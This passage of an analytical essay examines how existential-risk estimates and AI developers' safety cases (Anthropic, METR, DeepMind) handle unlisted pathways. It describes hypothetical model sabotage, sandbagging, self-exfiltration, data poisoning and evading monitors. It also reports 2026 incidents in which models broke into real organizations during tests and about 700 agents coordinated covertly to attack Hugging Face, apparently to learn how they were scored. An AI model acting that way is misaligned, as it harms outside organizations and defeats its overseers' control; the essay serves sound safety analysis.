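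What counts as unforeseen also depends on how broad Ord's categories are. The philosopher Stefan Schubert commented on Dickens's essay that the categories may cover most possible risks, even if nobody has thought of many of the specific dangers within them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, artificial organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, which might escape the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. An outbreak of such bacteria could count as an engineered pandemic or as an unforeseen risk. Unless someone settles such questions in advance, nobody can check whether 1 in 30 was a good estimate, even after new dangers appear.

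### Multiplying the steps of one pathway

Ord reaches his 10 percent figure for AI in two steps. He thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 percent chance that they will then lose control of their future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first circulated in 2021). He originally gave each step a probability that assumed the earlier steps had happened.

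| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation, at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
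| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Both this figure and his earlier one cover only the risk from power-seeking AI, and he wrote that there are "lots of other ways to be worried about AI". For example, a dictator could use obedient AI systems to take permanent control, or AI could make nuclear war more likely. Aird could not tell which of these Ord's 1 in 10 includes. Comparing it with Carlsmith's figure could therefore mislead, and a low probability for one chain of events cannot show that AI is safe.

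The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a common mistake with such chains the "multiple stage fallacy". He argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, because they avoid probabilities close to 100 percent. Six steps at 80 percent each give a combined probability of 26 percent, but at 95 percent each they give 74 percent. People also forget that if the earlier steps happen, that is evidence about the later ones, and they overlook routes that skip a step.

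Yudkowsky's example is from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. With a 50 percent chance at each, Trump had about a 2 percent chance overall. Trump won, but that one result cannot prove the estimate wrong. However, a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he seemed, which should raise his chances in the later ones.

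A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 percent chance at each stage, or weak, with a 10 percent chance. Before the race, he has a 50 percent chance of getting through any given stage, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6 percent. The correct figure is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27

or 27 percent. The error is the same as multiplying the failure rates of two pumps that share a common cause. In Carlsmith's chain, if safe systems turn out to be much harder to build, it also becomes more likely that flawed ones will do great damage and that people will fail to stop them.

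Multiplying the steps is valid if each probability takes the earlier steps into account, as Carlsmith's are meant to. Writing the steps down lets readers see where they disagree, whereas a single overall guess hides the same judgments. The bias can also go the other way. If safety depended on six precautions all working, the same reluctance to go above 80 percent for each one would give at most a 26 percent chance of safety, and so at least a 74 percent chance of disaster. Someone who writes the argument both ways and gets very different answers has learned that their estimate depends heavily on the format.

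The steps are also partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers similar material but adds a separate condition, that some AI systems know what they are and whether they are still in training. Using the same steps doesn't produce agreement either. When Carlsmith asked reviewers for their own probabilities, multiplying each reviewer's probabilities gave results from far below 1 percent to more than 75 percent.

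### Decisions the number could change

Ord's probability for unforeseen risks tells readers roughly how incomplete he thinks his list is, although it is not a measurement. He defends giving numbers by saying that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these risks and describe them only in words. "Serious" could mean one in ten or one in a million. Still, estimates vary widely even for a described pathway, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are not good enough for governments to use. That objection is stronger for unforeseen risks, because there is no mechanism to examine.

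If the four large risks missing from the 1930 list are typical, people discover one about every 20 years and would find four or five more in the next century. Ord's total of 1 in 30 then implies about 0.75 percent for each, several times his figure for nuclear war but less than a quarter of his figure for engineered pandemics. That seems neither absurd nor well supported. Ord suggested plotting the dates when people discovered each risk to see whether discoveries are slowing down, and saw no particular sign that they are. Astronomers use a similar method to estimate how many large asteroids they have yet to find, but asteroids are much easier to count than kinds of catastrophe.

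Comparing the rows with one another is also unreliable. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies the optimizer's curse to such rankings. When several estimates contain random errors, the highest is likely to rank first partly because its error was upward. In titotal's simulation, the top threat was typically overestimated more than 50,000-fold. That figure depends on the assumed size of the errors, and titotal calls the result highly uncertain and not rigorous science. Still, the tendency of top estimates to be too high is a good reason not to move money between causes just because one row is slightly higher than another.

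The estimate for unforeseen risks makes little difference to many decisions. Suppose better institutions could reduce every risk in the table by 1 percent of its current size. This would lower the total by 0.19 percentage points using Ord's figure for unforeseen risks, or by 0.16 using Pamlin and Armstrong's. A project aimed only at unforeseen risks would be 33 times as valuable on Ord's figure as on theirs, but it is hard to say what such a project would do. Pamlin and Armstrong suggested better monitoring and research into unknown risks. Ord wrote that people cannot work on these risks directly, but may reduce them by making the world take its future more seriously.

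The number matters more for what happens after this century. If people eliminated every named risk but unforeseen ones stayed at 1 in 30 per century, humanity would survive for another 30 centuries on average. If they stayed at 1 in 1,000, it would survive for another 1,000. Preventing a catastrophe now would therefore save a much longer future if the unforeseen risk were lower. Thorstad (2022) argues more generally, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. Ord avoids this conclusion by expecting the risk to fall as humanity learns to manage it, but that would also have to be true of dangers nobody has yet identified.

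The row for unforeseen risks also matters to anyone who thinks the named risks are small. If AI and engineered pandemics each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the other rows would still add up to almost 6 percent, and more than half of that would come from this row.

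## How AI developers argue that their lists of pathways are enough

Toby Ord gave a single estimate of the risk from AI over a whole century. AI developers ask a narrower question, whether one model, as they currently use it, could contribute to a catastrophe. In 2025 two of them published arguments that a current model posed little risk of this kind. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed pathways and gave reasons why each was unlikely. Google DeepMind named two abilities that a model would need for any pathway of a certain type, and argued that its own model lacked at least one of them. Each argument has to cover pathways nobody has thought of, and outside reviewers have examined how well it does so.

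### Nine representative pathways

The *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4, a language model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for programming, might act on its own and against its developers' intentions in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. It excluded deliberate misuse by people. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and gave no number because Anthropic's staff did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on one. Without numbers, nobody can add up the risks from each pathway and compare the total with a limit, as a reactor's owner can.

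Each of Anthropic's nine pathways ends in an intermediate outcome that would make a catastrophe more likely, such as misleading safety research or a hidden weakness in the company's software. Anthropic rated each pathway by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be. The table gives those ratings and shows which pathways stayed on the list in two later reports.

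| Pathway in October 2025 | Frequency | Complexity | On the list in February 2026 | On the list in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time | High | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Low | High | Yes | Yes |
| Planting weaknesses in code for later models to use | Low | High | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate | Yes | Yes |
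| Leaking the company's secrets | Low | Low | No | No |
| Copying itself to an outside server and running there | Low | High | Yes | Yes |
| Running inside the company without the usual safeguards | Moderate | High | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Yes | No |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Yes | No |

Anthropic called the nine pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance against catastrophic risk as a whole. It expected the overwhelming majority of that risk to pass through one of these intermediate outcomes, or a similar one that the same precautions would address.

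The Reactor Safety Study similarly argued that every large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel. But people can disagree about whether a new pathway is "similar" to an old one far more easily than about whether fuel has melted. They can also decide whether it is similar after the pathway turns up, which makes a claim of similarity hard to disprove.

### Reaching pathways that are not on the list

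Anthropic declined to argue that its list was sufficient. It said that it was making a narrower claim, that its evidence also largely answers any other sabotage pathway that poses a severe risk. In one respect this claim is broader, because it has to hold for pathways nobody has described. It shifts the burden from the list to three general claims about the model:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
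- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

The claims about reliability and concealment count against a pathway with difficult steps, because the model would probably fail visibly, and a handful of detected attempts could lead the company to restrict or withdraw it. The claim about goals counts against a pathway that requires misbehavior in many separate conversations, because only a model with a consistent aim would keep misbehaving. This reasoning applies to any pathway that requires difficult steps or frequent misbehavior, even if nobody has listed it.

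It hardly applies to a pathway that takes only one simple action. Leaking secrets is the only one of the nine pathways with low ratings for both frequency and complexity, and Anthropic considered it the least well mitigated and the most likely to lead to a significant incident. The company also expected a leak to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the other pathways. The best place to start looking for gaps in the list is probably among other easy, one-time actions by a model that could have serious consequences.

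Relying on general claims also exposes the argument to a common-cause failure. If Anthropic's audit of the model's goals missed something important, that would weaken the case against every pathway, listed or not, for which Anthropic relies on the audit. Anthropic acknowledged that its argument depended on all of its findings about capabilities, goals and safeguards.

The company ended its argument with a table of 13 load-bearing claims, each paired with events that would undermine it. Five of them, slightly simplified, are:

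| The conclusion needs this to be true | This would undermine it |
|---|---|
| The audit can detect dangerous goals | An experiment produces a model that gets past the full audit and still carries out a listed pathway |
| Many forms of monitoring reveal what the model does | A new model goes to work where fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of its behavior |
| People take part in all critical safety and security research | The model does nearly all the work in one such area, and no expert regularly reviews it in depth |
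| No major government relies heavily on a Claude model | A credible report says that a government with access to Claude uses a language model this way |
| Progress is gradual | Developers give a new model at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) |

This is a register of assumptions with signposts, much like one Boeing could have used to spot the problem with MCAS. Several entries are specific enough for an outsider with access to check. However, none of the 13 is about whether the list of nine pathways is complete. Some of the warning events count only if they affect "the pathways discussed here", and discovering a pathway unlike the nine is not one of the warning events.

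### METR's verdict

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read Anthropic's unredacted report and other internal material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it divided Anthropic's argument into claims and graded each one. One claim was that low risk on the nine pathways indicates low sabotage risk overall. METR agreed with this claim and graded both the reasoning and the information behind it "Sufficient".

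METR used "Sufficient" to mean that it had flagged no problems or only minor ones. It discussed its disagreements with other parts of the argument at length but gave no reasons for this grade. The grade's value therefore depends on how likely METR was to notice a missing pathway. METR does not describe drawing up its own list before reading Anthropic's, and the car experiment suggests that people who start from somebody else's list tend to overlook what it omits, even when they know the subject. METR did notice that, within two of the pathways, Anthropic had concentrated on how a model might spoil experiments and paid less attention to how it might steer researchers toward the wrong ones.

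METR had stronger doubts about the general claims. It thought a model might pursue a bad goal "instinctually", without reasoning about it in writing, in which case the claim about concealment on complex tasks would not apply. It also complained that Anthropic had not explained how it rated the complexity of some pathways, mainly sabotaged research and corrupted data. This omission also weakens the argument about unlisted pathways, since the general claims cover those only if they are complex or frequent. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

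As part of the review, METR listed assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look more innocent than it was. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

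METR also planned to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

### From nine pathways to six

In February 2026 Anthropic published a broader *Risk Report* (2026), which covered sabotage, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk. The sabotage section concerned a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and listed eight pathways, which Anthropic again called sufficiently representative. The list no longer included leaks. That omission is defensible in a report on catastrophic risk, since Anthropic had already judged that a leak would contribute little to a catastrophe. But it also removed the one example of a simple, one-off action, the type of pathway that the general argument covers least well.

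Anthropic also changed its claim about unlisted pathways. It now said that the listed pathways, together with others that have similar risk factors and similar mitigations, "collectively cover the vast majority of relevant risk". This is easier to defend than a claim about any severe pathway, because it allows a small share of the risk to come from other pathways. Anthropic estimated neither that remaining risk nor the total. The wording also makes the claim difficult to test, because a new pathway counts against it only if existing precautions would not address it, and nobody can examine such pathways in advance.

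Anthropic lowered its ratings for several protections. In 2025 it had rated its limited dependence on AI for safety research a moderate protection and thought that deliberate underperformance was unlikely to more than triple the time an experiment takes. In February it rated that protection weak and changed "triple" to "quadruple". It also downgraded monitoring from strong to moderate as a defense against a model copying itself out, and from moderate to weak for use in governments. Some safeguards had improved, including the automatic monitors for its programming tool. Its overall risk rating remained "very low but not negligible".

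METR reviewed a nearly identical version of the sabotage section in March 2026. It accepted the conclusion but found several supporting claims weak without further analysis. It also knew of minor misbehavior by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected that similar behavior remained undetected. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A record that short, like the Shuttle's 24 safe flights, can rule out only fairly frequent causes of failure.

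By April the list had shrunk to six pathways. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model, left out the two pathways based on external use because Anthropic had released the model to only a small group of customers. It rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The omission was reasonable as long as the release stayed small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that models of this class became generally available in June. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted his reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Anyone still using the April list after the June release would have had to restore the two pathways.

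The scope also changed between February, when Anthropic's description of sabotage included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, and April, when it excluded "honest mistakes". Such a change shortens the list without making anyone safer, as do the rules that let repository analysts ignore people digging up waste on purpose.

The April update also lists ways a model could come to have bad goals or habits. Anthropic divided these into sources that leave detectable signs in the data from the later stages of training and sources that do not. Every source falls into one of these groups, because the second is defined as everything outside the first. Analysts can search the data for the detectable sources. For the others, which include a model that deliberately produces harmless-looking data, Anthropic relied on tests of the finished model and on arguments about what such a model could do.

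### Acceleration before full automation

In May 2026 METR published a review of another section of the February report, on automated research. In that section, Anthropic worried that AI could speed up research enough to upset the balance of power between and within countries, or to cause a catastrophe if the AI itself had dangerous goals. Anthropic rated this risk very low and considered Opus 4.6 far from able to fully automate the necessary work.

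METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the overall argument missed a route to the danger, in which AI substantially speeds up AI research before automating all of it.

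A simple calculation shows why full automation is not necessary. If AI does a fraction f of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual pace, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the work makes research twice as fast, and automating 90 percent makes it ten times as fast. These figures are simplified, because in real research some steps have to wait for others. But even if a developer shows that a model cannot do everything, the model might still speed up research by a dangerous amount.

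METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. In October, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR again questioned a risk report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

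In November METR published a much deeper investigation. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said METR also concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

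Research had therefore sped up before full automation, by the route that METR had found missing in May. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. This does not prove that the February rating was wrong for Opus 4.6, because faster research is not itself a catastrophe and the estimate includes later models. Anthropic withheld much of the analysis, partly to avoid helping others go faster, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. McCandlish promised a separate analysis from the company in the following weeks.

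### DeepMind's two necessary abilities

Google DeepMind tried to make an argument that would not need a list. Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, considered scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. They argued that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way, for two reasons:

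- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and of the setting it operates in.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both statements are true, the conclusion holds for every scheming pathway, including those nobody has imagined. The argument has the same form as the one from melted fuel. It also has a backup, because a model that turns out to have one of the abilities is still safe if it lacks the other.

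As with two pumps, the backup adds less protection if a common cause could defeat both parts. For example, a model could hide both abilities at once by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

The tests also bear on only part of the risk:

P(severe harm) ≤ P(model has both abilities) + P(severe harm without both)

The last term is another form of the unlisted risk. Even perfect test results would not change it, because it depends on whether the two abilities are necessary. DeepMind could not use physics to show that they are, and relied on expert opinion and a comparison with human employees.

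### Looking for pathways that need neither ability

Six outside reviewers examined the argument for about one day a week over three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes how they searched for ways to cause severe harm that did not require both abilities. They brainstormed their own pathways, then worked out four in more detail. They recommend that reviewers do this before reading the developer's analysis, so that it does not limit their ideas.

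The reviewers' pathways fell into two groups. In the first, a current model weakens a company's safety measures, either on purpose or because people rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the weakness. In the second, a model causes the harm directly, by acting against its developers' wishes or by taking advantage of unsafe conditions that people created by mistake. Barrett and colleagues noted that ordinary unreliability could also cause severe harm.

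Over-reliance and unreliability do not require stealth or situational awareness, but they are also not forms of scheming. They therefore count against DeepMind's very broadly worded main claim, but not against the narrower claim about scheming that DeepMind seems to have intended. The reviewers could not tell from the paper whether mistakes, or human misuse combined with scheming, were in scope. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied a definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

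The reviewers used accidents to test whether stealth is necessary. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, one change passed ordinary checks in a system that could do great damage, so nobody needed unusual skill at hiding anything.

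These examples weaken DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They do not refute the claim about scheming, since nobody caused either accident on purpose, and Knight's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold. A saboteur would still have had to get a harmful change past the same checks. But if an honest mistake can get past them, sabotage may not require the stealth of the most skilled humans. The examples therefore cast more doubt on how much stealth DeepMind said was necessary than on whether stealth is necessary.

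The premise had little support. DeepMind described its evidence on human oversight as threat modeling and examples, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph, which they considered an intuitive analogy. They also questioned the analogy because AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than people can review, and many copies may make the same error at once. The tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini performed poorly on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

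The reviewers judged the argument as if DeepMind had used it to decide whether to deploy the model, although they could not tell whether it had. That is a harsh standard for what may have been exploratory research. They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly, which also allowed them to find the weak points.

### Completeness claims and defeaters

DeepMind's argument is an example of a safety case, in which developers usually divide a main claim into smaller ones. "The risk is low" might become "the risk is low on this pathway", repeated for each item on a list. The argument then also needs the completeness claim, which is that low risk on every item means low risk overall. If developers leave this claim out, the argument still depends on it as a hidden assumption. METR graded the completeness claim separately, a practice worth copying even though METR gave no reasons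 for its grade. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's argument lacked some of the claims needed to connect one step to the next.

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason why an argument might fail. Some defeaters are evidence that a claim is false, as CrowdStrike was for the claim about human oversight. Others remove the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For instance, if a model may be sandbagging, a low score no longer shows that the model lacks an ability, though it may in fact lack it.

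The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0, which aims for a case in which no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Two of them each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters in every step, and then criticized the other's work. Under this method, a developer must answer each defeater or assess the remaining risk and explicitly accept it. DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself and still expected its case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that it had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

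Looking for defeaters is easier to organize than looking for pathways, because reviewers can go through the case and ask how each claim could be false. But a list of defeaters can also be incomplete, and estimating how many are missing is just as hard as it is for pathways.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Mylius tried to make the search for pathways more systematic. He started from a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside a company. He used STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, to list unsafe control actions, then chose some of them and traced what could cause each one. He concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss, and suggested using it to check the coverage of existing safety measures.

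The study offers a repeatable way to find defeaters, including those that involve people and procedures as well as the model. But it is a single worked example and cannot show how many causes STPA missed. STPA also needs a description of who uses the system and who oversees it. Barrett and colleagues found none in DeepMind's paper, so an outsider could not have applied STPA to that case without guessing.

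### Comparing the lists with the incidents of 2026

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the break-ins happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, and that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. According to a critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration was to blame and that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back.

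Anthropic had already described some of what went wrong. In its April *Alignment Risk Update*, it warned that Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles, and that the model's hacking skill made it better at this. Anthropic also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

None of the six pathways on the April list or the nine from 2025 ended with a model breaking into an unrelated organization during a test. The two external pathways that Anthropic had dropped didn't cover this either, because they concerned organizations that used Claude.

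The incidents were also partly outside the scope of Anthropic's lists, which were meant to cover actions that make a later catastrophe much more likely. These break-ins fell far short of that. The lists also exclude honest mistakes, which might apply if a model attacked real systems because it thought they were part of an exercise. The incidents therefore do not refute Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but they are evidence against using the lists as a guide to what its models might do to outsiders.

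These cases are also outside the scope of DeepMind's argument, because they involved neither its model nor severe harm. But a model that mistakes a real company for a simulated one has too little situational awareness, which makes it more dangerous in that setting. When harm does not involve scheming, lacking an ability does not always make a model safer.

A larger incident at OpenAI bears on one of Anthropic's assumptions. From July 11 to 13, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its August 2026 investigation, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

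In its February *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that complex plans would have trouble spreading among copies of Claude. According to the report, if a large piece of information connected with misbehavior reached hundreds of copies over a few days, a human operator would probably come across it, most likely in time to stop the spread. Anthropic's lists did not cover OpenAI's models, but at OpenAI, hundreds of agents joined an attack within three days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI concluded only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

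Anthropic was describing everyday use under its own safeguards, while OpenAI was running a test under different ones, but both companies relied on the assumption that agents could not coordinate unnoticed. AI developers know about the earlier incident, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island never heard about Davis-Besse. Developers could check the assumption in their own systems by planting a harmless message and measuring how far it spreads before anyone reports it.
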